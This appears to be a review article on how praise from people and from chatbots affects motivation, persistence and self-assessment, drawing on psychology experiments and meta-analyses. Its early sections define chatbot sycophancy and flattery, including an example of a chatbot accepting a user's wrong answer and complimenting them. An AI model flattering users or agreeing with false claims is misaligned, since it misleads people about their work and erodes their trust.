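# Effects of machine-delivered praise on user motivation and self-assessment

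## What is machine praise, and how could we tell whether it works like human praise?

Machine praise is a positive evaluation of a person's work, effort or qualities by a computer program. Examples include a chatbot telling a student that a draft essay is excellent, an exercise program flashing "Great job!" after a correct answer, and a robot complimenting a child's drawing. Older programs chose from a fixed set of phrases. Chatbots run on large language models, which compose new text for each reply, so they can praise specific features of an essay or a piece of code, much as a teacher would.

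The student might put another evening into the essay, or decide that it needs no more work. She might believe that she can write essays, or expect a higher grade than she is going to get. None of these follows from the others, and an experiment that measures one gives little information about the rest.

Praise from software might work like praise from a teacher if people apply social rules to any computer that shows social cues, even though they know it is a machine. The idea that people do this is called the "computers as social actors" hypothesis. But praise may also matter because somebody formed a judgement and meant it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) describes an earlier study by Lipnevich and Smith in which some students who thought a computer had written their feedback discounted the praise because they assumed the program gave everybody the same positive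 comments.

### What counts as praise

A chatbot's reply often contains several kinds of remark at once. Suppose the student's essay argues that her city should stop charging bus fares. The reply might include any of these:

- Praise: "This is an excellent essay."
- Agreement: "You're right, the buses should be free."
- Validation: "It makes sense that you feel strongly about this."
- Encouragement: "You can get this finished by Friday."
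- Corrective feedback: "Your fare figure is from the wrong year."

Praise is a favourable rating of what a student did, which distinguishes it from agreement, validation and encouragement. A reader can agree with a bad essay, or praise a good one while thinking its conclusion wrong. Validation means telling people that their feelings, actions or views are understandable or right, without rating their work or ability. Encouragement is about something the person has not done yet.

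Psychologists' definition of human praise requires the evaluator to be a person. Henderlong and Lepper (2002), in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, adopt an older wording in which praise is a positive evaluation "made by a person of another's products, performances, or attributes". The evaluator must also consider the standards behind the evaluation valid, which is hard to apply to software. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, keep the products, performances and attributes but drop both requirements about the evaluator, so a sentence counts as praise because of its content, regardless of who or what produced it.

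The two definitions differ on whether bare confirmation counts as praise. Henderlong and Lepper class "That's right" and "You scored 90%" as neutral acknowledgement, not praise, while Vennemeyer and colleagues count "That's correct" as praise of the lowest intensity. A researcher who uses Vennemeyer and colleagues' definition will therefore find more praise in the same transcript, and will classify a maths tutor that only marks answers as giving mild praise. In this report, such remarks count as feedback rather than praise.

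Praise also differs in its target. Person praise is about who someone is ("You're a wonderful artist"), process praise is about how they worked ("What a careful job you did"), and outcome praise is about what they produced ("What a wonderful oil painting"). The distinction comes from research on children. Corpus and Lepper (2007), who give these examples of praise for a young painter, note that theorists have long suspected that person praise does less for motivation than the other two.

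Flattery is praise given regardless of whether it is deserved, so nobody can recognise it from one sentence alone. If a chatbot tells a student "This is an excellent essay" and the essay is excellent, the praise is accurate, but it may still be flattery if the chatbot would have written the same thing about a poor essay. To find out, one has to look at what it writes about poor essays. Whether praise seems excessive also depends on what is expected of the person. Vennemeyer and colleagues compare a five-year-old and an engineer who each solve a simple sum. Warm congratulations suit the child but look excessive for the engineer.

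Sycophancy is a broader term for an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or praise users more than the facts warrant. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes politeness, warmth, appropriate empathy and genuine agreement unless they reduce accuracy or scrutiny of the user's claims. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separately labels agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true one, and exaggerated praise of the user. If a user answers 5 when the right answer is 6, and the chatbot accepts the 5 and adds a compliment, the first and third labels both apply.

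Ordinary readers also seem to distinguish flattery from agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read conversations with a chatbot and rated its behaviour. Ratings of "excessive flattery" clustered with ratings of eagerness to please, while ratings of support for the user's viewpoint formed a second cluster and ratings of enthusiasm a third. The clusters correlated only weakly to moderately (between 0.27 and 0.62), so an experiment on a chatbot that agrees too readily is not necessarily an experiment on praise.

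### Motivation, self-efficacy and self-assessment

Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting in itself. Psychologists often measure it with a free-choice period, when they leave the materials on the table after the required part of the session and record how long the participant continues. In a 1971 experiment by Edward Deci that Henderlong and Lepper describe, adults praised for solving puzzles spent more of this period on the puzzles than adults given no feedback.

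Asking people how much they enjoyed a task is easier than measuring their behaviour, but their answers may not match what they do. Vansteenkiste and Deci studied people who had lost a competition but met a set standard. Some got positive feedback for meeting it and others got a reward. The rewarded losers showed less intrinsic motivation in their behaviour than those given feedback, but reported just as much enjoyment. A chatbot study that relies on an enjoyment questionnaire could therefore miss an effect on effort.

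Henderlong and Lepper recommend measuring motivation later and in a different setting, because someone who keeps working in front of the person who praised them may be working for more praise, which is extrinsic motivation. They also recommend measuring it after a setback, because kinds of praise that have similar effects after a success can have different effects after a failure. For the student, researchers could check whether she keeps writing the next week with the chatbot closed, or after a bad grade.

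Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate, for example, how sure they are that they can write a persuasive essay of a thousand words. Self-assessment is a person's own estimate of how well they did or how able they are. Researchers usually ask for it as a score, a grade or a rank. Calibration is how closely that estimate, or the person's confidence, matches actual performance. Measuring calibration requires a true value for comparison, which is harder to establish for an essay than for a quiz with an answer key because graders may disagree.

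Praise that raises self-assessment can improve or worsen calibration. If a student who got nine out of ten questions right guesses that she got seven, and praise raises her guess to eight and a half, her self-assessment becomes more accurate. The same increase would make her guess less accurate if she had got five right.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Suppose someone takes a ten-question quiz and gets 6 right, but guesses that he got 8. He believes he did better than 70% of the other people who took it, when he did better than 50%. On one question he is 95% sure of his answer, but it is wrong.

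In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) name each of these mistakes. Guessing 8 instead of 6 is overestimation, by two questions. Believing he beat 70% when he beat 50% is overplacement, by 20 percentage points. Being too certain of an answer is overprecision.

A perfectly calibrated person who is 95% sure will still be wrong one time in twenty, so a single miss doesn't show overprecision. If he gave twenty answers with 95% confidence and only twelve were right, that would be strong evidence of it. But being too sure that one got a question right is also a way of overestimating one's performance, so confidence in single answers mixes the two errors. Moore and Healy regard this as a basic flaw in much of the literature. About three quarters of the overestimation studies they reviewed used this measure.

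Participants divided 100% probability among the eleven possible scores, from 0 to 10. The average of that distribution is the person's estimated score, and the narrower the distribution, the surer the person is. This method can show that someone is too sure of a score that is too low, which ratings of single two-option questions cannot reveal.

They also had participants guess the score of another quiz-taker picked at random, and calculated overplacement as

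(own estimated score − other's estimated score) − (own actual score − other's actual score).

If the man in the example thinks the other person got 7, and the other person actually got 6, his overplacement is (8 − 7) − (6 − 6), or one question. Subtracting the actual difference matters because some people who think they did better than others are correct.

These errors can go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 quizzes each, a mixture of easy, medium and hard. On the hard quizzes, students averaged 0.71 correct answers but believed they had got 1.50. On the easy ones, they slightly underestimated their scores, averaging 8.86 but believing they had got 8.64. When comparing themselves with others, students placed themselves too low on hard quizzes and too high on easy ones. Moore and Healy argue that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse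 information about everyone else's, so their guesses about themselves stay too close to what they expected beforehand, and their guesses about others stay even closer.

Students can overestimate their scores on a hard task without being praised, so an experiment that praises everyone and finds overestimates has not shown that praise caused them. The wording of the praise also affects what a study should measure. "Excellent work" is about a person's own score, while "better than most people's" is directly about rank, so a study that records only one kind of estimate may miss the effect.

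### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The question of whether machine praise works like human praise combines several questions, and researchers have used different experiments to study them. They can compare praise with no praise from the same machine, present the same feedback as coming from a human or an AI, or compare real human feedback with real AI feedback.

Comparing praise with no praise from the same machine tests whether the praise has any effect, but the result depends on what the unpraised group gets instead. Henderlong and Lepper describe a 1976 experiment in which children praised for their drawings later drew for longer than a control group, but the adult had deliberately ignored the control children throughout. In a second study by the same experimenters, the adult showed interest in the control children without praising them, and the difference in drawing time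 was no longer statistically significant. The difference in the first study may therefore have arisen because being ignored discouraged the control children, rather than because praise motivated the others.

A chatbot study would repeat that mistake if it compared a praising reply with a curt one, or with none. The fair control is a reply of similar length that contains the same corrections and the same signs of attention, without the compliments. A critical chatbot is not a fair control either. Rehani and colleagues used conversations in which the chatbot either agreed with and flattered the user or challenged them, and readers saw the two versions as differing in agreement, challenge, validation and flattery. That is fine for testing a rating scale, but in an experiment on motivation, nobody could tell which difference had caused the effect.

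A school deciding what to buy needs to know how real AI feedback compares with real human feedback. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, pooled 41 studies of this comparison, with 4,813 students. Performance was 0.25 standard deviations higher with AI feedback (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60), while students' opinion of AI feedback was 0.20 lower (−0.67 to 0.27). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the intervals are wide enough that either kind of feedback could have a real advantage, and the results varied greatly between studies.

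Even if students clearly did better with either AI or human feedback, we would learn little about praise, because the feedback differs in wording as well as source. Kaliisa and colleagues cite a study of English-language teachers in China, in which ChatGPT gave more feedback than the teachers did and more of it was praise, while the teachers more often gave information and asked questions. Software also responds in seconds, while teachers take days. If students worked harder after the AI feedback, the cause might be the amount of praise, the amount of feedback, the speed or the source.

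Only the label comparison isolates belief about the source. The researcher holds the feedback constant and changes the source label, which is what recipients are told about who or what wrote it. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) did this with 148 people learning to make pictures with code. One AI model wrote all the feedback from the same prompt template, with the same balance of encouragement and correction, though the wording varied because each comment responded to a particular person's code. Some participants read that the feedback came from an AI, and others that it came from a human teaching assistant. Both groups waited 60 seconds for it. Another group got AI-labelled feedback after five seconds, so that the study could separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the label.

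However, of the 50 people who read that a human had written their feedback, 23 did not believe it. The main analysis left those 23 out, so it estimates the effect of a human label that people accept. Leaving them out weakens the protection that random assignment gives against bias, because belief in the label was not randomly assigned. Believers and disbelievers were similar on the measures taken beforehand, which makes bias less likely, but they could still have differed in ways that nobody measured.

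Vu and colleagues had one researcher write all the messages for both a "human" tutor and an "AI" tutor. Each of 27 introductory computer science students had one text-chat session with each tutor. The researcher followed a script with the same praise for both, such as "Nice work, you did that without help!" After ten students, the researcher worried that knowing the label might affect the tutoring, and tutored the rest without knowing it. The conversations still varied with the problems, and nine students cautioned that this might explain the differences they had noticed.

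Participants in both studies received praise under either label, so neither study can show what the praise added. If people work longer under the human label, it could be because human praise motivates them more or because they think a person is looking at their work. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs four groups: praise and no praise, each under a human label and an AI label. Suppose praise adds eight minutes of voluntary work when people think a human wrote it and three minutes when they think an AI did. In that case the machine's praise works, and believing that a human wrote it adds another five minutes.

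## What does praise from people do to motivation and persistence?

On average, people who receive praise for a task later spend somewhat more of their free time on it. This is more true of adults than of children, and results vary, with some experiments finding that praise increases the time people spend and others finding that it reduces it.

In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 studies of money, prizes and "verbal rewards", their term for praise and other positive feedback. In a typical experiment, people work on puzzles and some of them get the reward. The experimenter then makes an excuse to leave the room, and during this free-choice period an observer secretly times how long each person continues with the puzzles instead of, say, reading the magazines on the table.

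People who had received verbal rewards scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on this measure than people who had not, and 0.31 higher when asked how interesting they found the task. An effect of 0.33 means the average praised person continued longer than roughly 63% of the unpraised group, compared with 50% if praise had no effect.

The effect of praise on free-choice behaviour was 0.43 for college students and 0.11 for children, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero. Praised children did report more interest, but a child who has just been complimented by an adult may call the game fun partly to please the adult, so the behavioural result deserves more weight.

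The pooled studies also don't establish what the praise itself contributed. In one experiment that Henderlong and Lepper describe, students working on hidden-figure puzzles heard that the average student finds four and that they had done better. They later showed more intrinsic motivation than students who had heard nothing. But the remark both complimented the students and informed them about their performance, and Henderlong and Lepper suggest that such information may account for the benefit.

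### The dispute with Cameron and Pierce

Deci and colleagues were partly answering an earlier meta-analysis, *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1994), which compared rewarded with unrewarded people in 96 experiments and concluded that reward does not, overall, reduce intrinsic motivation. Cameron and Pierce found one exception, when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task, and described the harm as minimal. Deci and colleagues estimated the effect on free-choice behaviour at −0.40 for rewards given simply for working on a task, −0.36 for rewards that depended on finishing it, and −0.28 for rewards that depended on doing it well.

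Much of the argument was about method. Lepper, Keavney and Drake (1996), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Rewards*, accused Cameron and Pierce of consistently misusing meta-analysis. Cameron and Pierce replied that they had included all the relevant studies and covered more reward conditions than earlier reviews. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, still called Cameron and Pierce's 1994 analysis seriously flawed.

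The dispute was mainly about money and prizes, and both sides found that praise raises intrinsic motivation on average. But one criticism matters for praise too. Henderlong and Lepper (the same Lepper) object that Cameron and Pierce routinely averaged over conditions with opposite effects. If one way of praising adds ten minutes of voluntary work and another removes ten minutes, the average effect is zero, and a teacher who relied on that average would be wrong about both. A positive average can also hide harmful kinds of praise.

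### Praise as information and praise as pressure

Deci and Ryan's cognitive evaluation theory offers one account of when praise helps motivation and when it harms it. The theory holds that people need to feel competent and to feel that their actions are their own choice. Praise supports their sense of competence when it shows them they are doing well, but it threatens their sense of choice when it reminds them that someone expects a certain result, because they start to see themselves as working for that person. Most praise does some of both, and the theory predicts that the effect depends on which aspect is more noticeable.

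Henderlong and Lepper describe two experiments that varied the wording of praise given to adults. In the first, by Pittman and colleagues, an experimenter told some puzzle-solvers, "Compared to most of my subjects, you're doing really well." The experimenter told others that most of the data so far had been unusable, but that they were doing really well and their data could be used if they kept it up. The first group later spent more free time on the puzzles than people who had received no feedback, but the second group did not. In the second experiment, by Ryan and colleagues, "You did very well on that one" increased later motivation, but the same sentence with "just as you should" added had no effect.

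In both experiments, controlling praise neither helped adults nor measurably harmed them, although the theory predicts harm. Henderlong and Lepper suggest that the statements may have been too mild. But Kast and Connor found that elementary school children who received controlling praise were less interested in word-search puzzles than children who got no feedback. When the praise mixed both kinds of message, girls also lost interest, but boys did not.

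Predictable praise may also come to feel like payment. In a four-week study by Birch and colleagues, preschool children tasted kefir, a yogurt-like drink. Some heard "You're a really good taster" whenever they drank it, and others earned snacks and film tickets for drinking it. Both groups liked kefir less at the end than at the start. A control group received the same treats without having to drink anything, and came to like kefir more. Praise is usually unexpected, which may be one reason it compares so well with money.

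Henderlong and Lepper point out that the theory is weakened because it is often hard to say in advance whether a given compliment is more informative or more controlling. If a researcher calls a compliment controlling only because motivation fell afterwards, that label doesn't explain why motivation fell.

### Other conditions that decide whether praise helps

Autonomy is one of several conditions in Henderlong and Lepper's review. Sincerity comes first, because praise is unlikely to affect a child who doesn't believe it. They suspect that children doubt praise that is effusive or very general. A child who hears "You're such an angel!", for example, may remember stealing cookies that morning. They also expect praise for hard work to fail if the child knows that she hardly tried, or that the adult couldn't have seen whether she did. These guesses are plausible, but Henderlong and Lepper admit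 that almost nobody had tested them. They also cite research in which adults had trouble noticing insincere flattery aimed at themselves.

People also learn from praise what counts as good work. In an experiment by Scheer, some children heard "Great!" while others heard "Great! I like the way you are sorting by shape." The second group performed better than both the first group and children who heard no praise. But the longer praise also included instruction on how to do the task, which may have helped more than the compliment. The study didn't measure whether the children wanted to continue. Inflated praise can also set the standard too high and leave a child anxious about living up to it.

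Praise that compares people with others is a riskier way to convey competence. Many studies have found that people work longer on a task after hearing that they beat their peers, but those studies did not track what happened afterwards. Henderlong and Lepper expect a child who has learned to judge her success by rank to cope badly when she meets classmates who are better, though they had only indirect evidence, from research on the goals children pursue.

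The remaining condition concerns attributions, which are what people think caused their successes and failures. A girl who thinks she failed a maths test because she didn't study can study next time, but she has less reason to try if she thinks she failed because she is bad at maths. Praise after a success may teach a child which of these explanations to use after a failure.

### Smart children and hard-working children

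Mueller and Dweck (1998) tested how praise affects motivation and persistence in six experiments with fifth graders, reported in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*. The first experiment had 128 children, aged 10 to 12, from three American public schools. Each child sat alone with an experimenter and spent four minutes on ten progressive matrices, puzzles in which one finds the piece missing from a pattern of shapes.

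The experimenter then told every child they had done very well and got at least 80% of their answers right. This was often untrue, as the children averaged 5.2 correct out of 7.9 attempted. After that, 41 children heard "You must be smart at these problems" and 41 heard "You must have worked hard at these problems." The other 46 heard nothing more.

Next, the children said what kind of problems they would like. Three options offered a chance to do well or look smart, and the fourth offered problems they would learn a lot from "even if I won't look so smart". The experimenter told them they would get the problems they chose only if there was time at the end, so that they wouldn't expect their choice to affect how hard the next set was.

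The next set was much harder. The children averaged 1.6 correct answers, and the experimenter told them they had done "a lot worse". They then rated, from 1 to 6, how much they had enjoyed the problems and how much they would like to take them home to work on. Finally, they tried a third set, which was as difficult as the first.

| What the child heard after the first set | Chose to do well or look smart | Wanted to take problems home (1–6) | Enjoyment (1–6) | Change in score, first to third set |
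|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, "must be smart" | 67% | 3.25 | 4.11 | −0.92 |
| High score only | about half | 4.30 | 4.52 | +0.13 |
| High score, "must have worked hard" | 8% | 4.53 | 4.89 | +1.21 |

The two praised groups ended up 2.1 problems apart, about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the changes in score. That is a very large effect for one sentence of praise. It is about four times the average effect of praise on free-choice behaviour in the meta-analysis, although the two figures measure different things.

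The children also explained their failure on the second set by adjusting a coloured disk with 36 segments. Those told they were smart gave 4.9 segments to not having worked hard enough and 16.5 to lack of ability, compared with 12.0 and 9.8 among those praised for effort. Mueller and Dweck had predicted this pattern, because children who learn that a good score shows they are smart may conclude from a bad score that they aren't.

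Disappointment could also explain this, if the children praised for intelligence had expected more of themselves. In their second experiment, Mueller and Dweck asked 51 other children the same questions before any failure. The children praised for intelligence did not expect significantly better results than the others, and they liked the puzzles and wanted to continue just as much. But 69% of them already preferred problems that would let them do well, compared with 12% of the children praised for effort. With 17 children in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences in expectations. Still, it suggests that a researcher who measured only enjoyment and persistence, and only after success, would have judged the two kinds of praise equally good.

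Children in the middle row of the table were also praised for the outcome, since they were told that they did very well and that their score was really high. As Henderlong and Lepper point out, no group went without praise, so the experiment can't show whether calling a child smart is worse than saying nothing. Praise for effort also didn't make children significantly keener to take the problems home than praise for the score alone. The groups differed on that question because calling children smart made them less keen.

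Persistence was also measured by asking the children a question. No child took any problems home, and the experimenters did not time how long anyone kept going. The scores on the third set are better evidence because they measure behaviour. In the sixth experiment, with 48 children, the groups differed significantly in enjoyment after failure but not in their wish to continue.

### Younger children, and a group without praise

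Kamins and Dweck (1999), in *Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism*, tested 5- and 6-year-olds for the same vulnerability. In one study, 67 children role-played tasks that went wrong and heard criticism of themselves, of the result or of how they had gone about it. In the other, 64 children role-played tasks that went well and heard praise of the same three kinds, such as "You're a good boy!" (person praise) or "You must have tried really hard!" (process praise). They then acted out a task with a setback. Children who had received person praise judged themselves more harshly after the setback, felt worse and were less inclined to persist than those who had received process praise. Criticism of the person had similar effects.

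The failures in that study were pretend, and the children answered immediately, with the adult still there. Henderlong's doctoral research, which Henderlong and Lepper summarise, dealt with both problems and added the neutral group missing from the earlier experiments. Preschool children solved puzzles and heard person praise ("You are a great puzzle-solver!"), process praise or a neutral statement such as "You finished both puzzles." Then they failed at another puzzle. Several weeks later, observers recorded how much the children played with the puzzles in their ordinary classroom. Process praise had worked best, but children who had heard person praise also played more than those who had heard the neutral statement.

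The results changed with age. Among children in the upper elementary grades, process praise again raised intrinsic motivation above the neutral level, but person praise lowered it for girls and made no difference for boys. On this evidence, person praise reduces motivation in ten-year-old girls, while four-year-olds who receive it only miss the benefit of process praise. This is a narrower claim than the popular advice never to tell children that they are clever.

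Praise for ability can work better than praise for effort while children are succeeding. Schunk praised third graders over several sessions, either with "You're good at this" or with "You've been working hard". The children praised for ability learned more and had higher self-efficacy. But children with more skill and self-efficacy persisted less on the final test. Henderlong and Lepper suspect that the praise for ability taught children to give up when work got difficult. One of their reviewers suggested instead that skilled children finish sooner and have less need to persist. Schunk's data can't separate the two explanations, because he never made the children fail.

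### Adults, and attempts at replication

Most users in workplaces and universities are adults, but most of this research is about children, as Haimovitz and Corpus (2011) noted when they extended the comparison of person and process praise to college students. In an older experiment by Koestner and colleagues, students who heard that their ability at a puzzle was above average spent more free time on it than students who heard that they worked harder than most people. The students praised for ability also chose harder problems and did better on them.

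Henderlong and Lepper think that the remark about effort may have embarrassed undergraduates who had come only for course credit. Praise for effort worked better when the experimenters had introduced the puzzle as a game, while praise for ability worked better when they had called it a test. Since this experiment also stopped after success, it doesn't contradict Mueller and Dweck, whose groups differed in persistence and enjoyment only after failure.

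Praise for effort can become praise of the person when it describes a trait ("You're a hard worker") rather than what someone did ("You worked hard"). Reavis and colleagues (2018), in *Effort as Person-Focused Praise*, reported that the label "hard worker" had negative effects on adults after a failure. Failure can cast doubt on a person's diligence just as it can on their brilliance, so praise that mentions effort can still be harmful.

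Li and Bates (2019) challenge Mueller and Dweck most directly. In their three studies, with a total of 624 children in China, praise for intelligence did not harm performance after a setback. Differences in schooling or culture might explain the conflict with the American results. But Mueller and Dweck's experiments were fairly small, especially the later ones, and very large effects from small experiments often shrink when other researchers repeat them. The drop in scores after praise for intelligence is therefore the least secure part of their finding.

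Tests of the wider theory have also shown small effects. Mueller and Dweck found that children praised for intelligence were more likely to describe it as a fixed trait, and Dweck later argued that a "growth mindset", the belief that ability can be developed, helps students cope with difficulty. Sisk and colleagues (2018) pooled 43 tests of programmes that teach this belief and found an average gain in academic achievement of 0.08 standard deviations. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023) estimated the gain at 0.05, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But in a large American trial, Yeager and colleagues (2019) found that a short online course raised the grades of lower-achieving students by about a tenth of a grade point.

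These programmes teach students about the brain and learning but don't praise them, so their weak results provide little evidence on whether a compliment changes how a child responds to the next hard problem. The results do make it less likely that one sentence of praise changes school performance by altering what a child believes about intelligence.

### Feedback that draws attention to the self

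Feedback, including praise, is less reliable than teachers and managers tend to assume. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from experiments with more than 23,000 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative. Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this, and people sometimes did worse after being told they had done well.

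Kluger and DeNisi argued that the effect of feedback depends on where it directs people's attention. It can direct them to the details of a task ("the second step is wrong"), to the goal of doing it well, or to themselves ("what does this say about me?"). They argued that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves towards the self, because people start managing their feelings and their image instead of working on the task. Praise easily draws attention to the self. In their data, feedback that included praise improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for feedback without it. This gap fits their explanation, but the studies with praise also differed from the others in other ways, so it can't be read as the effect of adding a compliment.

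An experiment by Baumeister and colleagues, which Henderlong and Lepper describe, comes closer to showing the process. Male students performed a driving-skills task, and the experimenter said "Very good!" whenever they reached a certain score. Afterward, they drove markedly worse than their own average. Performance also dropped when the praise came at random points, which suggests that scores weren't simply falling back after the students' best moments. It dropped too when the praise was about something irrelevant to the task, such as the person's appearance. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that praise had made the students self-conscious, which disrupted a skill that works best without much thought. They measured only how well the students drove, so the students may have been just as willing to continue.

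## What does praise from people do to the recipient's view of their own ability?

Praise can raise people's belief in their own ability, though usually less than success does. Sometimes people take praise as a sign that the speaker expected little of them.

Bandura (1977) argued in *Self-efficacy* that people judge what they can do from four kinds of information: what they have managed before, what they have seen others manage, what others tell them ("verbal persuasion"), and how their body feels. For example, people may take a pounding heart as a sign that they aren't up to the task.

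Albert Bandura ranked persuasion below success as a source of belief in one's own ability, because words alone give people no experience of doing the thing. Suppose a therapist tells a man who is terrified of dogs that he can stroke one. If he panics when the dog comes in, he will probably stop believing her. A man who has already stroked several dogs has better evidence of his ability, so one bad encounter lowers his confidence less.

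Bandura's evidence came mostly from the treatment of phobias. In many experiments, telling patients that a treatment was highly effective made little consistent difference to their improvement. Bandura admitted that this was a poor test, since the experimenters had praised the treatment rather than the patient and had rarely checked whether patients believed them. He thought persuasion could still make people try harder if they also got practical help. Without that help, he expected them to fail, distrust the person who had encouraged them and lose confidence.

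Persuasion in Bandura's sense is closer to encouragement than to praise. Praise usually follows a performance, so the recipient already has some evidence of their ability. The meta-analysis *unique effects and moderators of effects of sources on self efficacy* suggests that this evidence matters most. Past performance was the main influence on self-efficacy in every group, and the other three sources, including persuasion, predicted it only weakly once the analysis controlled for performance. But people who do well also tend to hear more praise, which makes the effects of praise and performance hard to separate.

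The dissertation *An examination of the effects of verbal persuasion* reports an experiment in which positive persuasion raised self-efficacy. Neither the speaker's expertise nor the strength of the arguments had a detectable effect.

The kind of praise may affect how competent people feel after they fail. In *Effects of person versus process praise on student motivation* (Haimovitz and Corpus, 2011), 111 college students worked on puzzles, received person praise, process praise or no praise, and then experienced failure. Those given process praise felt more competent afterwards than those given person praise. However, a preregistered experiment with 150 American children aged about eight found no difference in self-evaluation between the two kinds of praise after the children failed at a harder puzzle.

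### When praise suggests low ability

Suppose Anna and Ben get the same score on an easy test. Their teacher tells Anna "Well done!" and says nothing to Ben. The psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer, who reviewed the research in 1992, argued that an observer, or Anna herself, might reason like this:

1. The teacher praised Anna but not Ben, although they did equally well.
2. Teachers praise effort, so the teacher must think Anna tried harder.
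3. Someone who has to try harder for the same score has less ability.
4. So the teacher thinks Anna is less able than Ben.

Criticism has the opposite effect. If both students fail a hard test and the teacher tells off only Ben, the teacher may seem to think Ben is clever but lazy. Psychologists call this the paradoxical effect of praise and blame.

Children under nine don't seem to draw this conclusion, possibly because they do not yet see effort and ability as trading off against each other. The effect became more common between the ages of 13 and 18. Kaspar and Stelz describe these findings in *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame* (2013) and extend the research to adults. They gave a version of the story to 141 people in Germany aged 11 to 96. In it, a teacher praises only student A after both students pass an easy test, and criticises only student B after both fail a difficult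 one. Participants explained in their own words why the teacher might do this, then rated from 1 to 9 how able the teacher thought each student was.

About 43% thought the teacher considered the criticised student more able, as Meyer would predict, but 47% thought the teacher considered the praised student more able, and 10% saw no difference. The answers depended partly on what people thought the praise was about. Among those who explained the teacher's behaviour only by the students' ability, 15 thought the teacher considered the criticised student more able and 4 thought the praised student. Among those who mentioned how much the teacher liked the students, but not ability, 17 thought the criticised student and 32 the praised student.

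Binser and Försterling (2004), in *Paradoxe Auswirkungen von Lob und Tadel*, also found a weaker effect when people attributed the praise to liking, and when they had just seen a picture of a social scene rather than one about achievement. They calculated that an average of 64% of participants in earlier studies had shown the effect, with large differences between studies.

The effect may also not depend on reasoning about effort. Manfred Hofer still found it when he told participants that both students had tried equally hard. He proposed that teachers praise results that are better than they expected, so praise directly reveals a low expectation. Miller and Hom's *Conceptions of ability and the interpretation of praise, blame, and material rewards*, a study of 79 pupils in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades, offers some support for each account. Praise lowered ability ratings among children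 who understood that needing more effort implies less ability. But children often explained that the praised child usually did worse, and many reached this view without understanding how effort relates to ability.

People interpret moral praise in a similar way. Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024), in *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, found that participants took praise for a good deed as a sign that the deed was less common and less obligatory.

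Most of these experiments asked observers what a fictional teacher thought, so they don't show that a praised student would think less of her own ability. A classroom study by Tacke and Linder, which Kaspar and Stelz describe, measured students' ratings of themselves. Over twelve lessons, students whose teachers did not praise their answers to memory questions began to rate their memory more highly, while students praised for the same answers did not. The unpraised students' ratings of their creativity did not change.

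The effect also requires that the speaker know how able the recipient is and judge students against each other rather than against their own earlier work. It is more likely with difficult tasks, where effort makes more difference, though the praise in the standard story follows an easy test. Private praise gives the recipient much less information, because she can't see who else did equally well without being praised. Researchers later tested the same inference with praise from a computer.

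### "Beautiful" and "incredibly beautiful"

Exaggerated praise might also carry an unintended message. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, counted praise as inflated if it contained a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect", whether or not the praise was accurate. Inflated praise in this sense is not always flattery, because a drawing could deserve it.

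Adults give more inflated praise to children who seem to need it. When 712 adults, mostly parents, wrote what they would say to imaginary children, 33% of the praise for children with low self-esteem was inflated, compared with 18% for those with high self-esteem. Brummelman and colleagues then filmed 114 parents at home as they gave their own child twelve maths problems. In about five minutes, parents praised the child six times on average, and a quarter of the praise was inflated. Children with lower self-esteem received more inflated praise, even when the researchers accounted for how many problems each child solved.

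In a third study, 240 children aged 8 to 12 copied a Van Gogh painting at a science museum in Amsterdam. Each child then got a handwritten note, supposedly from a professional painter. Some notes said "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", others said "You made a beautiful drawing!", and the rest did not comment on the drawing. The children then chose what to draw next from four pairs of pictures, each with an easy version and a hard one. An experimenter told them that they might make many mistakes on the hard ones but would learn a lot.

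The lower children's self-esteem was, the fewer hard pictures they chose after inflated praise and the more they chose after plain praise. With no praise, self-esteem made no difference. The effects were fairly small: compared with children of average self-esteem who received the same praise, those one standard deviation below average chose about 0.26 fewer hard pictures out of four after inflated praise and about 0.29 more after plain praise. Adding the word "incredibly" significantly reduced hard choices only for children more than 1.3 standard deviations below average, or roughly one in ten if self-esteem scores follow a bell curve. It increased hard choices for children more than half a standard deviation above average.

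Brummelman and colleagues think inflated praise sets a standard that children with low self-esteem fear they won't meet, although they didn't measure this fear. They checked two other explanations. The children found inflated praise as sincere as plain praise, and did not conclude that the painter thought they had little ability. The second result counts against Meyer's explanation here, but it isn't a strong test of his general idea, because the painter didn't know how well each child normally drew and the children had no classmate's note to compare with their own.

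When children can make that comparison, they seem to draw Meyer's conclusion. Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023), in *You did incredibly well!*, had 63 children aged 10 to 13 read about pairs of students who each got 7 out of 10 questions right but received different praise. Inflated praise could make a student seem less smart but more hardworking. The children's suspicion had some basis, since teachers in a separate study gave more inflated praise to pupils from poorer backgrounds than to equally successful pupils from richer ones, and were more inclined to attribute the poorer pupils' success to effort.

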